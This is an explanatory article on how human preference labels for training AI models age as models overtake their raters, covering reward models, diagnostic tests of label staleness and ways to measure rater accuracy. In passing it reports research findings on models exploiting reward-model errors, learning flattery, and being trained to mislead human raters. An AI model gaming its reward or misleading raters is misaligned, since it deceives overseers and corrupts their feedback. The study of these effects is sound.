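# How Long Human Preference Data Stays Useful as AI Models Overtake Their Raters

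## What human preference data is and how it can expire

Human preference data are records of which of two or more AI model outputs a person judged better. Developers use them to train models in qualities that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as tact or clarity, and to rank finished models. The people who make these judgments, called raters, may be crowd workers, trained annotators, or experts in a field such as medicine.

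Each recorded verdict is a label. The shelf life of labels is how long both they and the raters remain accurate enough on the current model's outputs for the intended use. Shelf life depends on why accuracy declines.

### From a choice to a trained model

A developer gives the current model a prompt, such as a request for advice on sleeping better, and has it write two answers. A rater reads both and picks one. Some rating forms offer a scale from "much better" to "much worse", but developers commonly reduce these ratings to a plain choice before training, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The first model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm,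 which learns by trial and error, adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works with modern neural networks. Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game, and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. People judged less than 1% of what the system did. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour.

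The saving comes from reusing human judgements. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, distinguish a human judgement on a single case from a reusable evaluator built from such judgements. Preference training involves both, so a verdict on one pair of answers becomes part of a standard applied to millions of answers that no person will read. Old labels can therefore keep influencing a model long after anyone has looked at them.

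### The Bradley–Terry formula

Reward models usually rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores, rA and rB, into the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so raters should pick A about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 would raise that to 88, and equal scores would give an even split. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73, because only the difference counts.

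Training uses the formula in reverse, searching for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising label changes the scores more.

Christiano and colleagues compare this calculation to the Elo rating system used in chess. In its common form, Elo puts player A's expected score against player B at 1 / (1 + 10^(−(RA − RB)/400)), where RA and RB are their ratings. This is the same curve in different units. One point of reward difference corresponds to about 174 Elo points, and a player with that lead should score about 73%.

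The formula has no term for the date of a label or the skill of the person who gave it. If raters split evenly between two outputs, training gives both the same score, whether they are equally good or one is far better in a way the raters cannot see. Christiano and colleagues partially corrected for this by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted agreement at 95% however large the gap in quality. This correction accounts for carelessness but not for raters who become less accurate as the outputs get harder to judge.

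### Four ways for labels to lose value

The most familiar cause is a change in the model's outputs. Raters compared text from an older version, and the new version writes differently, so the reward model has to score text unlike the text it learned from. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues saw it in 2017, when they tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. An agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced volleys that repeated endlessly. The labels in that test were accurate, because they came from a program that read the true game score, but they no longer covered what the agent was doing.

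*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models lose accuracy under distribution shift. Their confidence was most misleading on answers slightly different from their training data, but matched their accuracy well on very unfamiliar answers. This is a problem for anyone relying on old labels, because a model's next version will often write answers only slightly different from the last one's.

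The standard remedy is to keep collecting data. Meta gathered preference data for its Llama 2 chat model in weekly batches, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company's reward models beat their rivals on test sets drawn from that model's own outputs. The comparison favors Meta's models a little, because the rivals had not trained on Meta's data. Lambert also advises collecting labels on outputs from the current family of models, though he concedes that the need for this "is not well documented". He describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers data weekly for six weeks, and warns that data a team cannot use in training right away often goes stale.

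A label can also stay correct but stop being useful. Answer A may still be better than answer B, but if today's model writes something better than either, training it to imitate A will make it worse. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong. A training method that learns only from the comparison may still benefit from the pair, but one that copies the preferred text also learns its faults, as can happen with translators' old corrections of machine translations.

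New comparisons on current outputs deal with both of these problems, but they don't help when raters can no longer tell which output is better. This is the only one of the four causes that concerns raters' competence. A rater who cannot follow either of two proofs still has to pick one, and may go by length or polish. Lambert lists wordiness and flattery among the biases that pass from preference data into models. Hiring more raters does not cancel out errors of this kind, because the raters share them. Yang and colleagues note that on tasks near or beyond expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help just to find the mistakes.

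Finally, people's tastes can change without their becoming worse judges. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) trained a separate small model on each participant's moral choices in one session and tested it on that person's later sessions. In three of the four settings, the errors grew over time for some participants. If these participants had merely been inconsistent, the error rate would have stayed steady, so the growth suggests that they had changed their minds. Much less is known about how ordinary judgements of quality change. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), most data on how people judge AI come from a single moment, from systems that were themselves changing, or from people who knew which system they were using. When a user complains that a model has got worse, the model may have declined or the user may have come to expect more.

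### Three points at which a model overtakes its raters

A rater's competence fails gradually. For example, a home cook might use a model to plan dinners, and the guests might vote on the dishes without knowing where the recipes came from. Their votes provide an independent standard. The cook's rater accuracy is the share of cases in which the cook, reading two recipes, picks the one the guests later prefer.

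The production crossover comes when the model's recipes are better than any the cook could write. The judgement crossover comes when the model picks the guests' favourite from the same pairs of recipes more often than the cook does. The end of human added value comes at the same moment or later still, when combining the cook's pick with the model's no longer does better than the model's pick alone.

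An invented example shows how the last two can differ. Out of 100 pairs, the model picks correctly in 80 and the cook in 70, so the model is the better judge overall. But on the 20 pairs with dishes from the guests' home region, which the cook knows well, the cook is right 18 times and the model 12. On the other 80, the model is right 68 times and the cook 52. Someone who can tell which pairs are regional can follow the cook on those and the model on the rest and be right 86 times, so the cook still adds something.

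The end of human added value cannot come before the judgement crossover, because while the cook is the better judge, one can improve on the model by asking the cook. The production crossover can come before or after the judgement crossover. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that producing something good requires searching through a vast number of possibilities, while judging a finished candidate does not. A cook may therefore recognise a good dish that he or she could never have invented. But the same asymmetry applies to machines. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that language models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them. A model could thus become a better judge of recipes than the cook while still writing worse ones.

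Lambert's description of current practice suggests that different kinds of human data do stop being useful at different points. He writes that machine-written text has largely replaced human writing in the example answers on which developers first train a model, except for some of the hardest problems. Academic studies find that machine-made preference labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage. The laboratories do not publish the mix of human and machine labels they use, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this is habit.

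### Whether judging outlasts doing

The main dispute is how long raters remain useful after the production crossover. The hopeful answer comes from early work on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise systems whose work they could not judge reliably unaided. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but not demonstrate, and their main example was a backflip. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, explicitly assumed that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A learner rewarded for good outcomes can go far beyond a teacher who can recognise them, while one that copies demonstrations typically cannot. Leike and colleagues allowed for exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, but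 thought that asking for an explanation would make evaluation easier again.

Jan Leike made the fullest case that judging work is easier than producing it in a later essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they could not build, and spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play. His best quantitative evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees choosing at random would still agree about 62% of the time if the conference accepted a quarter of its submissions, and committees that agree may share a mistake. The essay also gives cases where judging is harder. Signing one's name is easier than telling whether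 a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in them, and many bad products are sold. Outputs built to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest ones.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025), is the best-known statement of the opposing view. Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences. They argue that training on such judgements "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the system cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They would instead use grounded rewards, which are signals that come from the world, such as exam results for a tutoring system or resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. People can still provide these rewards. Someone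 who has eaten a cake and reports that it was tasty is giving a grounded reward, while an expert who rates the recipe beforehand is not. Users could also help correct the choice of signals by reporting how satisfied they are.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) holds that a model can never exceed its judge's ability to tell better answers from worse ones. Its own simulation suggests a less strict limit. When a judge whose scores correlated at only 0.5 with true quality chose the best of 4,096 candidates, the choice achieved about half the improvement that a perfect judge's would have. The limit is stricter when a developer keeps training a model against a fixed reward model. The reward model's scores keep rising, but true quality peaks and then falls as training begins to exploit the reward model's errors. The limit therefore depends on both the judge's accuracy and how hard the model is trained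 against it.

The two camps are also partly talking about different things. Leike and colleagues' assumption is about judging outcomes, and the raters of 2017 could watch the robot land, but a rater who reads a model's medical advice doesn't see what happens when someone follows it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings after acting on a model's answers, especially for accuracy and relevance. Leike's essay leaves open how much easier it is to judge work than to do it without feedback from the real world, for instance when a reviewer must assess code without running it.

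A harder disagreement is over whether people can judge models far more capable than themselves. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, written by a critic of the hopeful view, attributes most of the difference between the critic's expectations and Christiano's to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. Leike's argument implies that a human judge with some assistance has an advantage over a generator of similar ability. It gives much less reason to expect an advantage over a far abler generator, which may also be a far abler judge. Leike doesn't expect unaided rating to last either. In a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said that developers can pay people to supply the answers for now, but eventually won't be able to.

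## Finding out why the labels are ageing

Fresh labels correct for distribution shift but not for raters the model has overtaken, so a developer needs to know why a reward model is losing accuracy before paying for more labels. They can tell most of the causes apart with one small labelling round that crosses old and fresh labels with old and new outputs.

### The old/new labelling test

The developer picks a few hundred prompts from the original data and keeps them fixed. Each prompt has an old pair of outputs, which the original raters compared, and the current model generates a new pair. Today's raters judge both pairs without knowing which is old. A reward model trained on the old labels also scores both pairs. Its scores stand in for the old labels on the new pairs, which the original raters never saw. The reward model must not have been trained on the old pairs used in the test, or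 it will look better on them than it is.

Suppose a company's model writes bicycle repair instructions. (The company and all its numbers are invented.) A workshop follows both sets of instructions in 200 old pairs and 200 new ones and records which set works better. Measured against the workshop's findings, the accuracies are:

| | Old pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on old labels | 76% | 60% |
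| Today's raters | 78% | 77% |

Only the top-right cell has failed. The raters judge the new instructions just as well as they judge the old ones, so the problem is distribution shift. The company should collect fresh labels on new outputs and retrain.

If the raters had scored only 59% on the new pairs, fresh labels would not have helped much. The new instructions might be too close in quality for anyone to tell apart easily, or the raters might be missing real differences. To find out which, the company could pair new instructions with others that the workshop found clearly worse. Raters who do well on those pairs were struggling because the earlier pairs were so similar, but the model has probably overtaken any who still do badly. Without a workshop, the company could only check how often raters agree with one another, which would not reveal mistakes they share.

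If the raters themselves have changed, fresh labels on the old pairs will start to contradict the recorded ones. Some contradiction is normal even without such a change. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own choices after three days and picked the same side in only 68% of 75 comparisons, so 68% agreement between old and fresh labels on that task would be no sign of change. Those choices concerned how an assistant should use what it remembers about a person, which is unusually personal, so a developer should measure this baseline on its own task. If different people do the relabelling, the baseline should be how often two raters originally agreed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had people rate how similar responses were, used two controls worth copying. It repeated some pairs after a long delay with the order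 reversed, and it included pairs of identical responses to catch inattentive raters.

Smaller drops take more pairs to detect. With 200 pairs per cell, the fall from 76% to 60% is about 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. A fall of 3 points would need about 1,700 pairs per cell to reach even two standard errors.

A developer with plenty of old and new labels can make a similar diagnosis by calculation. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicted employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Their method trains a second model to tell the two states' records apart, and gives most weight to the records it cannot place confidently, which form a shared group. The rise in error then splits into three parts:

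new error − old error = (S_old − old error) + (S_new − S_old) + (new error − S_new)

S_old is the error on the shared group when outcomes follow the old pattern, and S_new is the error on that group when they follow the new one. In preference data, a large first part means that the new data contain more of the pairs that were always hard, and reweighting the old data may be enough. A large second part means that similar pairs now get different verdicts, so the old labels may mislead. A large third part means that the new outputs are unfamiliar and need their own labels. The calculation doesn't show whether verdicts changed because tastes changed or because raters became less able to do the task, so it doesn't replace the workshop. An average can also hide a failure in one area, so *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for the subgroups where performance fell most, after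 an expert has set the smallest group size and the smallest loss that matter.

### How much accuracy is lost when every label is correct

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the old/new test, but without human raters. The researchers trained language models, called judges, to pick the better of two answers. In each pair, one answer matched a known solution and the other did not, so every label was correct.

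The answers came from four weak models and five strong ones, which were mostly newer. On DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, the weak models solved 17–26% of the problems and the strong models 42–50%. A second set, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so that a judge could not go by differences in style between models. The pairs from weak and strong models used the same questions. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score about 25%.

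Every judge trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points in mathematics and 0.1 to 1.8 points on MMLU-Pro. Training judges on strong models' answers instead raised their scores on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points in mathematics and 1.3 to 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro. The judge with the largest drop scored 71.4% on weak models' mathematics answers and 65.2% on strong models' answers. Its replacement, trained on strong models' answers, scored 71.1% on strong models' answers.

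Out-of-date training does not explain all of the loss. Before any training as judges, the same language models also scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on the strong models' mathematics pairs, perhaps because a strong model's wrong answers are more plausible. The gain from retraining is therefore the better measure of staleness, because both judges are scored on the same pairs. Rater failure cannot explain that gain, since no rater's opinion entered the labels. But the two groups of models came out within about nine months of each other, and the tasks had definite answers, so the effect may be a different size for larger jumps in ability or for matters of taste.

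Singh and colleagues also tried giving an old judge some extra training on strong models' answers, which takes fewer resources than training a new one. They conclude that this removes most of the new judge's advantage, but their raw scores suggest the opposite. The extra training raised accuracy on strong models' answers by 3.3 points for one judge, 0.7 for another and nothing for the third. Judges trained on such answers from the start stayed about 4 points ahead of all three. These new judges also did fairly well on weak models' mathematics answers, scoring between 3.3 points worse and 2.1 points better than the judges they replaced.

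New questions often hurt judges' performance more than new answers did. In mathematics, judges scored up to 10.2 points lower on questions absent from their training than on new answers to familiar questions. The labelling test therefore keeps its prompts fixed. If users have started asking about electric bicycles, the reward model may fail on the new topic even though the AI model's writing style has not changed.

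Correct labels can also go out of date for a theoretical reason. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit people's preferences exactly, the best reward model depends on which outputs were in the sample. Suppose raters prefer a funny reply to a thorough one, a thorough one to a short one, and a short one to a funny one. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, so the best compromise depends on which comparisons are most common. If the next version of the model writes more short replies, the best scores change, even though no rater has changed their mind.

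### Reward models on later batches of production data

Losses can be much larger in a working product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Raters repeatedly compared replies for how engaging they were, and Meta retrained its reward models as the data came in. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with raters' choices on logged conversations from four batches in late 2024. Meta trained each model on all data up to the date in its row.

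| Newest training data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell 15 points on a batch dated 25 days later. On raters' own conversations with the characters, it fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is chance level. Retraining restored the accuracy each time, with little or no loss on older batches.

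The September model's performance fell at once and then stayed level, which does not look like gradual ageing. Nie and colleagues suggest that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. How long to trust such a reward model may therefore depend less on its age in months than on whether it was trained on any data from the current batch.

These results point to distribution shift more than to changing tastes. Meta kept its instructions to raters nearly constant, and the December model could fit the labels from all four batches at once, which would have been difficult if December's raters had contradicted September's. The results cannot rule out rater failure. The labels record which reply a rater found more engaging, with no independent standard, so 74% agreement means that fresh labels are predictable, but raters could be making consistent mistakes. Replies that score well may also fail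 to engage users. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high share, but a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. The team now treats shares above 65% as a sign that training has begun to exploit the reward model's errors.

Nie and colleagues also found that the choice of test set can hide a real improvement. When each test pair had one rater's label, a reward model's accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where all three raters agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. A fresh test set should therefore have several raters per pair, although keeping only the unanimous pairs also removes the close ones.

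As *Llama 2* reports, Meta was already collecting comparisons from its latest model before each new round of tuning in 2023.

### Closer pairs and changing tastes

Raters can appear to have been overtaken when the outputs have only become closer in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two outputs differ by one point of reward, a rater picks the better one 73% of the time, and two raters agree with each other 61% of the time. If the difference shrinks to half a point, those figures drop to 62% and 53%, even though the raters are as skilled as before.

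In Meta's *Llama 2* paper, the reward model for helpfulness agreed with raters on 80.7% of the pairs in which they called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those in which they called one negligibly better or were unsure. The share of these near-ties grew over successive batches as the chat model improved, so average accuracy could fall even if accuracy at each strength of preference stayed the same. Reporting accuracy separately for each strength of preference removes the effect of this changing mix.

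Developers can also make the candidate answers differ more. Meta drew the two answers from different variants of its model and varied how random the sampling was. *A-RSI* (2026) automates the same warning sign by counting the prompts that still produce answers with different rewards. It replaces the pool of prompts when that count falls too low, because a prompt whose answers all earn the same reward teaches the model nothing. With human raters, a rise in near-ties is harder to interpret, since people who miss real differences also report ties. Only pairs with a known, large difference can show whether the answers have become too similar or the raters are missing differences.

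Changing tastes produce a different false alarm. If customers come to want shorter repair instructions, raters who share the new taste will contradict old labels that were right when they were made. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) adapt preference training to this case by dating each label and reducing its weight exponentially as it ages. In most of their experiments, a label lost 5% of its weight at each time step, so its weight halved about every 14 steps. They simulated the drift, for example by switching the source of the labels from one reward model to another partway through the data. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, their method predicted current preferences up to about 20 points better than ordinary training. When preferences had not changed, the two methods did equally well.

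None of this drift came from real users, so a developer cannot use the results to decide how quickly to discount its own data. Discounting by age can also do harm if the developer is wrong about why the labels are ageing. When a model has overtaken its raters, the newest labels are the least reliable, and a method that favours recent labels gives them the most weight.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

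If the test points to distribution shift, two methods can reduce the need for fresh comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting a reward model trained on old preferences to the current model's responses, and found that the current model then improved faster. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) instead has an off-the-shelf language model score each output directly, without training a reward model. People preferred the summaries this produced 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on labels from a language model of the same size. Such a scorer can't become outdated through training on old outputs, but it has its own blind spots.

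A reward model cannot refresh itself with its own labels, so fresh labels have to come from outside the training loop. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) tracked a scorer for AI-generated images whose correlation with an outside panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Updating the scorer on its own labels helped less each time, and the peak correlation after an update fell from 0.50 the first time to 0.19 the fourth. Fresh test pairs also have to come from outside, because a test set ages along with the data it resembles. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) drew its human-preference test from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models' answers, so that the collection can be repeated as models and tastes change.

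| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The old reward model fails on new pairs, but today's raters do well on old and new pairs | Distribution shift | Label current outputs and retrain on old and new data together |
| Accuracy falls mainly on new topics or kinds of request | Changed prompts | Label outputs for the new prompts |
| Raters prefer new outputs to both outputs in an old pair | Old labels still correct, but old outputs surpassed | Keep the comparisons, but stop using the old outputs as examples to imitate |
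| Raters struggle on new pairs but do well when the difference is known to be large | Closer pairs | Compare more varied outputs and use several raters per pair |
| Fresh labels contradict old ones on the same pairs more often than the baseline | Changed tastes, instructions or workforce | Check the instructions and workforce first, then relabel or discount old data |
| The reward model's scores jump while an outside measure of quality falls | Training exploits the reward model's errors | Stop training against it and refresh it with outside labels |
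| Raters miss large, known differences between new outputs but still judge old pairs well | Overtaken raters | Stop buying unaided labels, measure rater accuracy, and give raters help or use another source of judgement |

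## Measuring how accurate the raters are

The labelling test can show that raters struggle with new outputs, but a developer deciding whether to keep paying them needs a numerical estimate of their accuracy. Any such estimate is only as reliable as the independent standard against which the raters' judgments are compared.

### Four standards for scoring raters

The most convincing way to measure a rater's accuracy is to use tasks with checkable answers. For example, a developer can run two programs through a set of tests and see which one the rater should have picked. Tests can miss faults and, more importantly, developers mostly need raters for work that nobody can check this way. A rater who judges short programs well may be much worse at judging the design of a large one.

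A developer can also plant errors, for instance by slipping a wrong dose into a good medical answer, and count how many raters notice. This works in almost any field, but the errors people think of planting may be easier to find than the ones models make. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem with an automated detector that reads a model's internal activity. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference data.) The detector was almost perfect at spotting bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on wrong programs from a model with more ordinary training. That test involved no human raters, but a rater who catches every planted error could likewise miss the errors models ordinarily make.

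Sometimes the outcome of following an answer becomes known later. The bicycle company's workshop could find out within hours which repair instructions worked. Advice about health or money can take years to prove right or wrong, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. A person also follows only one of the two answers, so nobody sees where the other would have led. Giving each answer to a random half of a group of users makes it possible to compare them, but this takes many users because luck also affects outcomes.

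Slower review by better experts is the standard that suits the widest range of work. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own outputs, had a more experienced team re-score 210 items that its ordinary raters had already scored. The ordinary raters matched the experienced team 91% of the time on average. However, both groups worked from the same guidelines, so comparing their scores would not reveal a mistake in the guidelines. Experts also disagree with one another, as they often did when comparing professional work for OpenAI's GDPval test, and a model may eventually overtake them as well.

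### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many developers report how often raters agree, because this doesn't require knowing the correct answers. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes them as measuring consistency, the extent to which different people give the same items the same labels.

When two raters disagree about a pair, one of them must be wrong, provided that one output really is better. If they disagree on 32% of pairs, they could both be right on all of the other 68%, or both be wrong, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 16% to 84%. Two raters who always pick the longer answer will agree perfectly, but they will be right only when the longer answer happens to be better.

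Agreement also falls when outputs are closer in quality, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts agreed much more often about three AI systems of clearly different quality than about six systems, several of which were similar in quality.

Some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for labels, subtracts it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

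Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each gave their usual mix of answers at random. When a developer shuffles the order of the two outputs, chance agreement is about 50%, so 68% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.36. Kappa can fall sharply when nearly all the answers are the same. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 pairs and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. Neither figure shows whether these two people would have caught a bad pair, because the materials contained hardly any.

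For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). The version for a single rater is:

ICC = variance between outputs / (variance between outputs + variance between raters + leftover variance)

Variance between raters arises when some people score everything higher than others. The remaining variance includes disagreement about particular outputs. An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means the score depends only on the output, while an ICC near 0 means it depends almost entirely on the rater and noise. By a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor and those of 0.75 or more are excellent.

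### Three psychiatrists, three standards

Experts can still disagree with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental-health problems, without knowing which of four models had written each response. They practised together for 90 minutes, then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptions of each score.

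Agreement among the three psychiatrists, measured by the ICC, was poor on every factor. It was highest for active listening, at 0.295, and lowest for boundaries, at 0.087. The boundaries factor covered how clearly a response explained the limits of what an AI can do. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC for boundaries only to 0.223. The psychiatrists also disagreed more on responses about suicidal thoughts, where mistakes could do more harm, than on responses about attention-deficit disorder.

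Interviews explained much of the disagreement about boundaries. One psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the other gave a 4.

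Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because agreeing would require someone to abandon a defensible view of good care. This argument is less convincing for boundaries than for care in general, because a developer could decide whether its model must say that it is an AI and put the rule in the instructions. Agreement would rise, but this wouldn't show which rule is better for patients.

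The results apply less to preference labels than to scores, because the ICC counts one rater being stricter throughout as disagreement, but strictness makes no difference when the same person compares two responses. Comparisons would not have helped much with boundaries, though, because one psychiatrist gave almost every response the same score. The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States. None of them scored a response twice, so the study cannot show how consistent each one was.

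None of these figures measures accuracy, because the study had no record of what helped patients. One of the psychiatrists said that no objective test exists for a good response.

### Estimating accuracy without known answers

A developer can estimate raters' accuracy from their agreement if it assumes that they make their errors independently, which is a strong assumption. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to use this assumption to estimate each observer's error rate in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response.

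A small example shows why this is possible. Ann, Ben and Cal judge the same pairs, and each is right more often than wrong. If a rater is right with probability p, call 2p − 1 the rater's edge, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For any two independent raters:

2 × (share of pairs on which they agree) − 1 = first rater's edge × second rater's edge

With three raters, there are three of these equations and three unknown edges. Suppose Ann agrees with Ben on 58% of pairs and with Cal on 58%, and Ben agrees with Cal on 52%. The only solution is an edge of 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for each of the others, so Ann is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cal are each right 60% of the time.

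The Dawid–Skene method can handle more raters and missing labels. It usually starts by treating the majority's choice on each pair as the right answer. It then estimates each rater's accuracy against those answers, uses the accuracies to recalculate how probable each answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Suppose Ann's estimated accuracy is 90%, and Ben's and Cal's are 60% each. On one pair, Ann prefers output A, while Ben and Cal prefer B. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, there is now an 80% probability that A is better, even though the majority chose B.

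Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the method to preference data in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate how often each rater answers "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer, instead of a single accuracy per rater. This reveals raters who call too many ties. They then give less weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

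The method fails when raters share errors, because it counts agreement that comes from a shared habit as evidence of accuracy. Suppose that Ben and Cal are still right 60% of the time, but both now tend to pick the longer answer, so they agree with each other on 90% of pairs. Ann is as accurate as before and still agrees with each of them on 58%. The same three equations now give an accuracy of 59% for Ann and 95% for Ben and Cal, which ranks the best rater last.

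*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which a method that assumes the judges are independent ends up assigning the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even when it is given every judge's true accuracy. The paper also proves that such a method can keep making a constant share of errors no matter how many judges it uses, even if each judge is better than chance.

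The method can still be useful. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study of medical tests, found that wrongly assuming independence gave biased estimates of accuracy, but that treating one imperfect test as the truth was much worse. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find mistakes that judges share. Their work concerns AI judges, but the advice applies equally to human raters. The developer still needs one of the four standards to get those trusted answers.

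### What random errors cost

A developer can compensate for random errors by buying more labels. Suppose a reward model has to learn that the shorter of two sets of repair instructions works better in 55% of pairs. Perfect raters would choose the shorter set 55% of the time. Raters who are right 70% of the time, and whose errors are random, would choose it in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of pairs. The shorter set's margin over 50% shrinks from 5 points to 2. In general, an accuracy of p multiplies this margin by 2p − 1, which here is 0.4.

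The random noise in an average of n labels shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To see a lean of 2 points as clearly as a lean of 5, the developer needs 2.5 times less noise, and so 2.5² = 6.25 times as many labels. In general:

labels needed, relative to perfect raters = 1 / (2p − 1)²

| Rater accuracy | Labels needed, relative to perfect raters |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 times as many |
| 80% | 2.8 times |
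| 70% | 6 times |
| 60% | 25 times |
| 55% | 100 times |
| 50% | No number is enough |

*ROPO* (2024) derives the same shrinkage for direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a matching limit for a version of this method that corrects for random errors at a known rate. In a simplified model, the shortfall from the best possible result is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (2p − 1), where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of labels. To keep this limit constant as p falls, n must grow in proportion to 1/(2p − 1)².

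The number of labels needed rises slowly at first and then steeply as raters become less accurate. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% roughly doubles it, while a fall from 60% to 55% quadruples it. One label from an expert who is right 80% of the time carries as much information as nine from raters who are right 60% of the time, so it is worth paying up to nine times as much for the expert's label.

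The formula also shows why a developer should measure accuracy on many pairs. If raters get 70% of 200 test pairs right, their true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 64% to 76%. The developer might then need 4 to 13 times as many labels as it would with perfect raters.

### Why more labels cannot cure a shared bias

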